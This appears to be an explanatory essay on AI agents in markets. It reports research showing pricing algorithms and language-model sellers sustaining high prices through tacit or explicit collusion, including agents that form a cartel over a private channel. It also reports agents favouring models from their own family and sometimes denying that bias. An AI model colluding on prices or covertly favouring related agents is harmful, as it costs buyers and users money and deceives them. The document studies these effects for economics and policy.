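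Suppose both drivers start with 6 karma points. The poorer driver bids 4, the richer driver bids 1, and the poorer driver goes first. The table shows five meetings between them, assuming there are no other cars. The bids are illustrative, not calculated equilibria.

| Meeting | Who is urgent | Poorer driver bids | Richer driver bids | Goes first | Balances afterwards (poorer, richer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
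| 1 | Poorer | 4 | 1 | Poorer | 2, 10 |
| 2 | Neither | 0 | 1 | Richer | 3, 9 |
| 3 | Richer | 1 | 5 | Richer | 8, 4 |
| 4 | Poorer | 5 | 1 | Poorer | 3, 9 |
| 5 | Both | 3 | 6 | Richer | 9, 3 |

In meeting 5, the poorer driver has an emergency but too few points left to win, because they spent 5 points in the previous meeting. The richer driver can win because they waited in that meeting, not because they have more money. This is the only meeting in which an urgent driver has to wait, and here it's unavoidable.

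The waiting costs over the five meetings add up to 14. In the auction, the total would be 32, because the richer driver would win every time: the poorer driver would pay only £3 even in an emergency. First come, first served would average 27.5 if each driver were equally likely to ask first. The auction does worse than first come, first served only because the drivers' wealth differs so much. If they were equally rich, its total would also be 14.

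Karma discourages exaggeration because a driver who always bids as if in an emergency soon runs out of points. Agents negotiating over computing time could have invented an emergency without this penalty. But the points must not be for sale. *CARMA* (2022), which studies rush-hour traffic, notes that trading credits for money favours people with high incomes.

Wealth could still matter if richer drivers had better software. Elokda and colleagues simulated a population in which half the cars planned far ahead and half were impatient. The patient cars saved more points and went first more often, though the difference was fairly small. A tax that rose with the square of a car's balance, with the proceeds shared equally, corrected the difference. These models also give each car its own account. A company that could pool its cars' accounts might have empty cars give way all day to earn points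 for those with passengers.

*Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024) reports that karma is not yet common in practice, and gives the example of food banks that bid for donations with "shares" instead of money. The shares they spend go back to all the food banks at the end of each day, as in the pooled version. At a junction, pedestrians can't book a tile, bid money or earn points, so under any of the three rules the junction would have to set aside time for them.

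## When does a convention among sellers' agents cost buyers?

Sellers' agents watch and respond to one another's prices, and buyers pay the resulting prices without having any part in setting them. When these responses keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement, economists call it tacit collusion.

### How a high price can last

Suppose four shops sell similar products that cost them £1 each. Every day, 1,000 shoppers each buy from one shop or buy nothing. The table uses the market model from Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), scaled up to 1,000 shoppers.

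| What the shops charge | Daily profit of each shop | Shoppers who buy nothing |
|---|---|---|
| All charge £1.33 | £82 | 17 |
| All charge £2.05 | £201 | 237 |
| One charges £1.50, the others £2.05 | £342 for the cheaper shop, £79 for each of the others | 93 |

The competitive price is £1.33, because at that price no shop can earn more by changing its price alone. The shops would earn the most in total if they all charged £2.05, but a shop that then cut its price to £1.50 would earn an extra £141 on the first day. The threat of a price war can deter it. If the other shops respond by dropping to £1.33 and it has to follow, it earns £82 a day instead of £201, so even a two-day price war costs it more than it gained. Shops that expect this response keep charging £2.05 without ever discussing it with each other.

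If the shops care enough about later profits, they can sustain any price between £1.33 and £2.05 in the same way, so the price they settle on is a convention. Charging £2.05 raises their total profit by £478 a day, which they share equally. Shoppers lose about £660 a day, because those who still buy pay 72p more and 220 others no longer buy.

### Algorithms that learned to punish price cuts

Software can learn this behaviour by trial and error, as Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues found in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They simulated two sellers that used Q-learning, a method in which an algorithm keeps a table of scores for its possible choices. Each algorithm could charge 15 prices, and it scored each one separately for every pair of prices that the two sellers might have charged in the previous period. A period had three steps:

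1. The algorithm charged the price with the highest score for the current situation, or sometimes a random price.
2. It observed its profit and its rival's price.
3. It updated the score of the price it had charged: new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the new situation).

The main experiment used α = 0.15, which set how quickly new experience replaced old, and δ = 0.95, which set the weight on future profits. Because the update includes the best score in the new situation, a price cut that leads the rival to retaliate gradually gets a lower score. Random prices were common at first and became rarer over time.

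Calvano and colleagues tested pairs of pricing algorithms that had no information about demand, could not communicate and were not instructed to collude. They measured profit gain, which is 0% if the sellers earn the competitive profit and 100% if they earn as much as a monopolist that owned both. The average gain was 85% over 1,000 sessions, and it stayed between 70% and 90% when the researchers varied how fast the algorithms learned and how much they experimented. Different pairs settled on different prices, and both sellers charged the same constant price in only 28% of sessions.

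High prices alone do not show that the threat of punishment sustains them, so Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period and then let it choose freely again. The rival cut its own price in the next period, and both prices then rose back, usually within five to seven periods. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small forced cut, the algorithm that had made it lowered its price further in the next period, as a seller expecting punishment might. Prices that were simply drifting back to a stable level would not fall further first.

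Most of the gain disappeared when the algorithms could not punish or had little reason to. Algorithms without memory, which cannot punish, earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. When δ was 0.35, so that future profits mattered little, the gain fell to 16%. The coarse grid of prices alone could account for up to 12%.

### What a few words in a prompt can do

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, placed GPT-4 agents in the same two-seller market for 300 periods. Each period, an agent received its costs, up to 100 periods of both sellers' prices, its own sales and profits, and the plans it had written in the previous period. It was not told how demand depended on price or that its rival was software.

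Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, with 21 runs of each. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit and to explore different pricing strategies. Prompt 1 added that it should not take actions "which undermine profitability". Prompt 2 instead added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Agents given prompt 1 also said, when asked, that undercutting typically increases sales, so this part of prompt 2 told the agents nothing new.

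The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92. Agents with prompt 2 charged an average of 1.69 over the last 50 periods. Agents with prompt 1 charged substantially more, sometimes above the monopoly price, and their combined profits came close to a monopolist's. When one seller used prompt 1 and the other used prompt 2, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the seller with prompt 2 charged less and earned more than the other.

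Agents with prompt 1 also wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether such plans affect prices, Fish and colleagues reset earlier runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent choose its price again. The new prices were 0.039 higher on average, about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by almost the same amount.

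The agents' punishments were mild. When a rival's price fell by 0.10, agents with prompt 1 set their next price only about 0.01 lower on average, and agents with prompt 2 responded even less. The Q-learning algorithms reacted much more strongly. Prices among language models may therefore depend more on the agents expecting a price war than on one actually happening.

A prompt can also fail to have its intended effect. Fish and colleagues rewrote prompt 2 to say that earlier profit is always better than later profit, which should have made undercutting more attractive. But the average price stayed at 1.69, and the agents mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often in their plans.

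Newer models behave similarly. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and prompt 1. The average price was 1.79, and profits were 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Neves and Bussmann (2026) also found prices above the competitive level in a two-seller market, and their results differed between English and Portuguese.

Agents that can talk to each other may fix prices explicitly rather than tacitly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they formed an ordinary cartel, explicitly agreeing on minimum prices by round 3. One agent had argued in round 1 that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without any direct channel, the agents matched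 one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but the evidence is weaker, because competition can also push sellers with equal costs to the same price, and Anthropic does not say how high the matched prices were.

### Would it happen in a real market?

Q-learning is slow. In a typical case, the algorithms in Calvano and colleagues' study took about 850,000 periods to settle, or roughly eight years at five minutes per period. A firm could train its algorithm in a simulator first, but much of what it learned would apply only to its training partner. When the researchers paired trained algorithms with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, much as agents trained to drive on the left did badly among those that drove on the right. The gain then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training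 time. Language models largely avoid this delay because they are already trained. In most of Lee's markets, the runs that settled did so within about 30 periods.

Buyers are better protected when there are more sellers. Early laboratory experiments rarely found tacit collusion among three people and almost never among four. Q-learning algorithms colluded more successfully, with profit gains of 64% for three sellers and 56% for four. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents running on the open model DeepSeek-R1. The agents' prices were 22% above the competitive level with two sellers and 36% above it with three, but only 11% with four and 3% with five.

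Most of these experiments used copies of one algorithm, which might find it easier to predict one another. Lee tested this with four shops run by different combinations of inexpensive models from four companies. Lee ran each combination 20 times, for 200 periods each time. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05, as in the example above.

| Models running the four shops | Profit gain | Average price |
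|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

Mixing models did not reliably help buyers. Profit gains averaged 31% in mixed markets and 40% in single-model markets, a difference that chance could easily produce. The market with one of each model had by far the lowest average price, but the difference between it and the single-model markets was no longer statistically significant after Lee corrected for testing seven mixtures.

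Some sellers earned low profits even though their prices were high. The GPT sellers earned less than they would have under competition because they charged so much that shoppers stopped buying. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the shops settled at 3.00, their opening price. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, although each earned less than half the competitive profit. In the example with 1,000 shoppers, about 930 would buy nothing at that price, so this convention would hurt both sellers and buyers.

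Keppo and colleagues found that some differences between sellers' agents limit price increases more than others. Pairing an agent told to maximise long-run profit with one told to think short-term cut the price increase from 22% to 10%. Giving one agent less data on its competitor's past prices cut it to 7%. But pairing a larger model with a smaller one only reduced it to 21%, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

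Prices can also look collusive by accident. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports a distinction between genuine collusion, which rests on rewards and punishments, and spurious collusion, in which algorithms fail to discover that undercutting would be profitable. In one example from *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), two identical algorithms with no randomness always try the same price at the same time, so neither learns what it would earn by undercutting the other. According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), Q-learning algorithms that experiment enough do not collude, and there is no evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

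This objection does not hold for the algorithms that Calvano and colleagues tested, because the forced price cuts showed that undercutting was unprofitable. The answer is less clear for language models. After the first 30 periods of Lee's experiment, Gemini and Claude agents lowered their own price in response to a new undercut only about a fifth of the time, so inertia may have kept their prices high as much as any threat of retaliation did.

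Buyers pay the same in either case, but a high price that nobody defends should be easier for a new seller to undercut. But that seller may have little reason to cut the price by much. In Lee's mixed markets, other sellers typically priced only a few cents below Gemini.

The way a firm sets up its agent can matter as much as the model. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied sellers of identical products, a market where most standard learning algorithms end up charging close to cost. Language model agents could keep prices high when they saw the prices rivals had charged in recent periods and set one price per period. Other agents saw only a summary of how their own past prices had performed, and chose probabilities for drawing prices over the next 25 periods. When these agents competed with each other, their prices moved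 towards the competitive level.

### German petrol stations

Keppo and colleagues consider language-model pricing too recent to have produced much public data, so the best field evidence concerns older software. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers did not know which stations had adopted it, so they looked for abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes happened around the time the software spread.

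A station might adopt software because its local market is already changing, and that change could itself affect the station's margin, the difference between its price and its costs. To separate the software's effect from the market's, Assad and colleagues used adoption by the company's headquarters to predict adoption by the station. They found that adoption raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In places with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software but rose if both did, by 28% in the 2020 version of the study. The pump price would rise by a much smaller percentage, since tax and the cost of fuel make up most of it.

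Tacit collusion fits this pattern better than improved forecasting alone. Software that only predicted demand better should also have helped stations with no competitor, and should have helped a station whether or not its neighbour had it. Collusion needs both stations, because one cannot hold a high price if the other keeps undercutting it. Clark and Ershov, who both worked on the study, say more cautiously that the software may have softened competition.

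The data include margins but not the strategies behind them. The stations' software might have learned to punish price cuts, or it might just have matched them so quickly that cutting no longer attracted customers. In both cases, drivers lose and the stations that share the market gain.

### What the law can reach

Competition law mainly targets agreements. Sellers are generally allowed to watch and respond to one another's public prices, even if they all end up charging more. Calvano and colleagues give two reasons for this leniency: tacit collusion is very difficult for people, and remedies are hard to design. Their results suggest that tacit collusion may be easier for software. The minimum prices that Anthropic's agents agreed in private would be a more familiar case for competition law, although a court would have to decide whether firms are responsible for an agreement that no employee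 made.

A merchant could also end up in such a market without intending to collude. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller to collude, its answer was no.

The leading American case on shared data involves RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that the company used private information from competing landlords to align their rents. The two sides settled in November 2025 without a trial or any admission of wrongdoing, and The Real Deal's *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit* (2025) reports that RealPage paid no financial penalty. A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026).

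The settlement bars RealPage from using competitors' private data to set rents and from training its models on active leases, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). ProPublica reports that RealPage must also stop surveying the market for such data, remove or redesign features that limit rent cuts, and accept a court-appointed monitor. Courts have also approved settlements with two of the landlords, Greystar in March 2026 and LivCor by July.

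Opinions differ on how much the settlement will change. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) presents it as protection for renters, while the law firm Taft told landlords that they could continue with "mostly business as usual". The experiments give some support to restricting data, since prices fell when Keppo and colleagues limited one agent's access to its competitor's past prices. But the agents in that study and in Fish and colleagues' raised prices using only information that any competitor could see, which the settlement still allows.

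Newer rules also focus on shared software or coordination. New York passed a law in 2025 against landlords using software that pools data from several owners to coordinate rents. California's Assembly Bill 325, also from 2025, covers pricing algorithms that competitors share, but only if they use them as part of a conspiracy or coerce others into adopting the recommended prices. EU law prohibits "concerted practices" as well as formal agreements, and under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines a firm cannot escape liability by blaming its algorithm. But EU law lets firms adapt independently to what they see their competitors doing. Two shops with separate agents that only read each other's public prices would probably fall outside all of these rules.

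Authorities could obtain a suspected algorithm and test it in a simulated market, as Calvano and colleagues suggest, which they can't do with a person. With a language model, the test would have to reproduce the exact prompt, the data the agent saw and how often it set prices, since each can change the result.

Even a successful test would not settle who should be held liable. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini agents did the most to raise prices, but they earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek agents that followed with slightly lower prices. Penalising only the seller that led the increase would therefore miss the sellers that profited most.

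## Does a better agent get its user a better deal?

The pricing experiments used imaginary shops, so no real owner gained or lost from the choice of agent. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bargained over real belongings for real people, some of whom had a weaker model without knowing it. The experiment found an agent quality gap, a difference in results between principals that comes from one having a more capable agent.

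### Four copies of one market

In December 2025, 69 employees at Anthropic's San Francisco office each spent a few minutes telling Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Their answers became their agents' instructions, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents traded in a Slack channel, where a program called on them in random order to post an item, make an offer or close a deal. The employees could not intervene or approve anything.

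Four copies of the market ran at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. The employees learned how the markets differed and which one counted only after a survey. The one that counted was an all-Opus market, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000, so nobody lost real money by having Haiku.

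The last column of the table gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per user | 2.07 more | 0.1% |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | 5.7% |
| Price of an item that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku in the other | $3.64 higher | 1.1% |
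| Price received as a seller, allowing for the buyer's model | $2.68 higher | 3.0% |
| Price paid as a buyer, allowing for the seller's model | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |

The average price was about $20, so the last two differences are each roughly an eighth of that. Some differences were much larger. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

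Anthropic warns that the agents chose their own trading partners, so the estimates could overstate Opus's advantage if it found better opportunities. This matters less to the user than to someone measuring haggling skill, because finding a keen buyer is part of a good agent's job.

A higher price moves money from one employee to another without changing the total surplus. Extra deals could increase that total, but Opus agents may have made deals that Haiku agents would otherwise have made. The published counts don't show which happened. The market whose deals were honored had 186, while the other three, two of which mixed Opus and Haiku agents, averaged 199.

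### Would the user notice?

The employees rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those by Haiku agents 4.06. Opus users were slightly more satisfied, but the difference was not statistically significant. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents may not realise they are worse off.

The employees had a better chance of noticing than most users would, because the survey showed them the results of all four markets. An ordinary user sees one price and has nothing to compare it with.

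Still, the survey is too small to show that users couldn't notice the gap. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. That split could be chance, but it would also be expected if about a fifth of users could tell the difference and the rest guessed. The average fairness rating can also hide unfair deals, because deals that are unfair in opposite directions can average out to 4.

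### Telling an agent to be tough

Some employees asked for a friendly agent, and others wanted one that would "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After allowing for the higher asking prices, the aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on sellers' prices. They also didn't make items significantly more likely to sell, or get buyers a lower price.

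The agents could follow instructions about style. One employee asked his agent to play an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it did so throughout its negotiations.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, also found that the model mattered more than the instructions. After a live round of trading, Anthropic re-ran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions, which gives much more evidence than two mixed markets can.

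Other experiments suggest that instructions can matter. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that warmer agents did better against other agents in an international competition run by MIT. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that people's prompting strategies affected how their agents performed, which Anthropic acknowledges is in some tension with its own findings. In the repeated pricing game that Fish and colleagues studied, a few words in the prompt raised prices substantially. A user with a weak agent probably can't make up the difference by telling it to be tough, but other instructions might help.

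### Trading well for the wrong book

An agent can also get a poor result because it doesn't know what its user wants. In Project Swap, employees at six Anthropic offices each brought a book to give away. They spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read, then sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. Each person also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could compare their ranking with the agent's.

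The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs. Ten books form 45 pairs, so a typical agent put about 27 in the right order, compared with 22 or 23 for random guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. But an agent could still bargain skilfully for a book its user would like less than the one it gave up. According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because of what the agents did not know about their users. In Project Deal, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

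In *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic analysis of markets with AI agents, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) give two reasons for such failures. The agent may misunderstand what the user said, or the user may not have said enough, perhaps because they don't know their own preferences well. Shahidi and colleagues expect better models to reduce the misunderstandings, but users may still say too little.

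One agent may be better than another because it runs on a better model or because it knows more about its user. An assistant that has handled someone's shopping for years would know things that a new one could not learn in five minutes, even if both ran on the same model. How much this knowledge matters depends on the task. Shahidi and colleagues point out that someone selling a home mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, whereas a buyer may care about light, parks, the number of bedrooms and much else.

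### When the seller's agent is weaker

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), an older simulation, compared a wider range of models. Nine models negotiated over cars, electronics and property, each playing both buyer and seller. Both agents knew the item's list price, but only the seller knew its wholesale cost. The buyer had a budget and made the first offer. The two could bargain for up to 30 rounds.

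To measure what a weak agent costs its user, the study treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and looked at 39 negotiations that every pairing in the comparison completed. The table applies some of the average discounts to an item listed at $20,000.

| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Average discount | Price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | $18,780 |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | $19,400 |
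| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | $18,980 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | $16,530 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | $17,750 |

Buyers with a weak agent paid about 2% more than buyers with a strong one, while sellers with a weak agent received about 9.5% less. The 9.5% is a share of the sale price, so the percentage loss in profit is larger. If the item in the table cost the seller $15,000, replacing DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-3.5 would cut the profit from $3,780 to $1,530.

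The list price may explain much of the difference between buyers and sellers. A strong seller gives a strong buyer only about 6% off, so a buyer that got no discount would pay 6.5% more. A weak seller can lose far more before the price falls to its cost. In Project Deal, where people sold used belongings without a shared list price, the buyer's model and the seller's model mattered about equally.

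Weak agents also made mistakes that have little to do with haggling. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its user's budget 11.8% of the time, compared with 0.5% for DeepSeek-V3. Qwen2.5-7B also sold below cost more often than any other model. Some buyers' agents revealed a generous budget and the seller raised its price to match, so they paid more than the list price.

A large budget could work against a user even without such a blunder. The agents tended to accept a price as soon as they could afford it, and average discounts were nearly 9 percentage points lower with the largest budgets than with the smallest. A richer principal can outbid others for scarce computing time, but it may do worse in a negotiation if it tells its agent how much it can spend.

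Which agent is best also depends on what the user wants. OpenAI's o3 got the best prices overall, but it closed fewer deals than average. GPT-4.1 made the most total profit as a seller by combining good margins with more sales. A family selling its only car might prefer o3, while a dealer with a full lot might prefer GPT-4.1.

All nine models are now old, but Project Swap suggests that differences between models still matter. Yale University has also analysed 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reports that the university promises unusually clear answers about which model does best and why, but its announcement does not name the models or the winner.

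### Does the agent's maker matter?

Every agent in Project Deal was a version of Claude. In an open market, agents from different companies would meet, and some may treat agents from their own company better.

In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) tested how considerate five models are towards other agents. In one test, an agent had just enough time on a shared set of computers to finish its work before a deadline. A second agent then arrived and could do nothing unless the first gave up some of its place in the queue. In other tests, an agent could comfort a colleague that had received abusive comments, or help one that was stuck on a proof. The agent saw a label naming the model it was dealing with.

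Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more considerate towards models from their own family, while Grok 4.3 was less considerate towards its own. Averaged across all tests, the difference between own-family and other recipients reached 13 percentage points for some models. Claude usually didn't mention the other agent's identity in its reasoning. When dealing with another Claude, it acknowledged a bias 10% of the time and denied one 3% of the time.

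Cassel and colleagues do not know the cause. A model might identify with other models in its family, or it might reasonably trust a model that it expects to reason as it does. The behaviour they measured looks considerate but need not come from concern for the other agent.

None of the four main tests involves bargaining over a price, so the effect on deals is uncertain. If two Claude agents haggled and both were a little generous, their concessions could cancel out. Favouritism seems more likely to matter when an agent chooses whom to deal with. If two shops make equal offers for the driver's last free hour on Friday, the driver's assistant might pick the shop whose assistant was made by the same company. The other shop would lose a delivery, and the driver, having lost nothing, would have no reason to investigate.

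### A shared taste for machine-written text

People who write their own listings may face a different disadvantage. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) showed language models two descriptions of the same product, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked which they would recommend to a client. The researchers showed each pair in both orders because some models tended to pick whichever came first.

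In the published results, all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time, so the models' preference doesn't seem to reflect qualities that people also value. The evidence from scientific abstracts is weaker because human judges in the 2024 version of the study also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, choosing them 167 times and the human ones 88 times. The models may have been choosing the better abstracts.

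*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026), a re-analysis, found no sign that models favour their own text over other models' text, after adjusting for how attractive each writer's text was and how much each judging model liked machine-written text in general. Across products, abstracts and film summaries, the preference for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The analysis would almost certainly have detected a preference of 5 points, but could have missed one below about 3.

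This is compatible with the favouritism that Cassel and colleagues found, because their agents saw a label, while Żatuchin's models saw only the text. Hiding the maker's name might therefore reduce favouritism towards a family, but it would not help someone whose listing sounds human.

Laurito and colleagues suggest that paying for AI-written text could become a "tax" on taking part in the market. The tax may be small if a cheap model can rewrite any listing, and since different models share the preference for AI-written text, one rewrite should work for all buyers' agents, whichever model they use. The tax would be more serious if companies restricted access to the models that write the most persuasive text. The models in these experiments are old, so newer ones could have a stronger or weaker preference.

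### Has the gap become a convention?

Most of these results come from single deals. Each negotiation in Zhu and colleagues' simulation stood alone, and Project Deal lasted a week, with four separate markets and mostly one-off items. The results show that a better agent can get a better price in a single deal, but not that both sides will come to expect that price and keep to it after the weaker side gets a better agent.

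Suppose the bakery and the driver would split the surplus equally at £60 a run if their assistants were equally good. The bakery's assistant is better, so for 26 weeks the price is £57. The driver then switches to an assistant as good as the bakery's. If the price returns to £60, the £3 discount came from the difference in quality between the assistants. If it stays at £57 because both assistants treat that as the usual price, the discount has become a convention, and it costs the driver another £78 over the rest of the year.

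A researcher could separate these explanations by making the same switch in many markets and erasing the record of past prices in half of them.

| Price after the switch, with the record | Price after the switch, without the record | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| £60 | £60 | Only the difference in quality kept the price low |
| £57 | £60 | The record holds the old price in place |
| £57 | £57 | Something else favours the bakery, such as a better alternative if talks fail |

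The experiment would also need markets where the driver's assistant starts out better. If some of these settled at £63 and stayed there after the agents became equal, that would show another price could have become the convention. The researcher should also look at what newcomers ask for. A new driver's assistant that opens at £57 after reading the record is responding to precedent, since it has not yet lost any negotiation. Because one early deal can influence hundreds of later ones, the statistical analysis should count each market, rather than each deal, as one observation.

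Repetition could also help people with weaker agents. If every shop pays £60 for a run, a poor negotiator only has to ask for the usual price. The list price in Zhu and colleagues' simulation probably limited buyers' losses in a similar way. Depending on when it forms, a convention could therefore preserve an advantage that stronger agents gained early or keep them from gaining one later.

### Compared with having no agent

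Whether a weak agent leaves people worse off depends on what they would do without one. Suppose an employee would accept $5 for an old lamp. An Opus agent sells it for $20 and a Haiku agent for $17.32, so the employee gains $15 or $12.32. If the lamp would otherwise have stayed in a cupboard, the employee is clearly better off even with the Haiku agent.

Shahidi and colleagues argue that this will be common. Cheap agents make it worthwhile to do many things that people now skip, such as getting quotes from dozens of firms or pursuing a small saving over several weeks. Agents could help most where one side has much more experience. A family might buy a home once a decade from someone who sells property every day, and an agent that draws on millions of past transactions could give the family the bargaining power of a frequent trader. A cheap agent would help people who can't afford the negotiators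 that wealthy people can already hire.

Project Deal offers some indirect support, since 46% of the employees surveyed said they would pay for such a service. But it had no market in which people traded for themselves, so it can't show how much better the agents did than people would have. In Zhu and colleagues' simulation, even GPT-3.5 got 3% off the list price from a strong seller, more than a shopper who never haggles would get. However, its tendency to exceed budgets could easily cost the user more than that discount saved.

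Having an agent narrows the gap between a user and the other side only if the other side doesn't gain more from its own agent. Zhu and colleagues imagine consumers with small models on their phones bargaining against merchants with large models in the cloud. A market could reduce this mismatch by offering everyone a capable baseline agent. If agents make negotiation easier, merchants could also replace fixed prices with individual bargaining. Shy or busy customers would then lose the protection of a fixed price, which gives them the same terms as skilled hagglers.

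Shahidi and colleagues also warn that a tool can be worth using for each person but produce a worse result when everyone uses it. Job applications have become so easy to send that many firms report receiving several times as many as before. Each applicant has good reason to send one more, but every extra application leaves the employer less time to read the others.

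## Is a group worse off when everyone has a separate agent?

Separate agents can also hurt a group whose members share a budget or a calendar. Paliskara and colleagues measured the loss by comparing teams in which each user has a separate agent to a single coordinator agent that serves all the users. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and tested up to five models. The teams included some whose agents could message one another and "silent" ones whose agents could not. Current models could handle each request on its own, so the comparison is meant to separate the effect of coordination from that of skill.

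### One night on a shared budget

In one scenario, four researchers share an overnight budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text a language model produces), but their jobs need 288 million.

| Researcher | Jobs | Tokens needed | What the researcher says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 40 tests | 72 million | They are the evidence for Monday's launch decision |
| Viktor | 10 experiments | 54 million | They are for a paper, and the later ones add less |
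| Omar | 40 routine checks | 72 million | Drop as many as you need |
| Rosa | A two-stage build | 90 million | Friday is fine |

All the jobs start automatically, and any agent can cancel anyone's job. If no agent intervenes, the budget runs out after about five hours. Most of the jobs need 15 hours, so almost nothing finishes. A good plan would stop Omar's and Rosa's jobs early, run all of Nadia's tests, and use the rest of the budget for Viktor's first five experiments, which carry about four-fifths of the value of all ten. But each agent knows only its own user's reasons unless it asks the others.

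The table shows how Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did in each setting, as a percentage of the best possible result. For the computing budget and the release queue, the score is the value of the work completed. For the clinic, it is the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without leaving another patient stranded. For meals and trips, it is how often the final order or booking met one user's particular request.

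| Setting | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Queue for releasing software fixes | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic, each patient gives all the facts at once | 83 | 71 | 89 | 85 |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls | 85 | 70 | 60 | 45 |
| Group meals and trips | 88 | 44 | 75 | 37 |

The agents in all these teams could talk to each other. The gap varied a lot between models and situations. In the clinic, teams running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol trailed their coordinator by 4 points when patients gave all the facts at once and by 36 when the facts were spread out.

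Silent teams reached only 7% on the computing budget with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5, and they rarely respected the request in the meals and trips. But in the clinic, they did at least as well as talking teams with four of the five models. Opus 5's silent teams succeeded with 81% of patients, compared with 69.5% for its talking teams in the same runs. Silent teams could keep up because every agent could read the clinic's calendar and patient notes, which let them share information without sending messages. Some may have done better because sending a message ended an agent's turn, which could delay bookings.

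### What went wrong

Many agents in large teams never did anything. On the computing budget, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents acted in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of 16, so the average number of active agents fell from 2.6 to 1.6. Teams with fewer active agents tended to score lower, as did teams that started late or used tokens on jobs that never finished. Paliskara and colleagues think no agent took responsibility for setting priorities.

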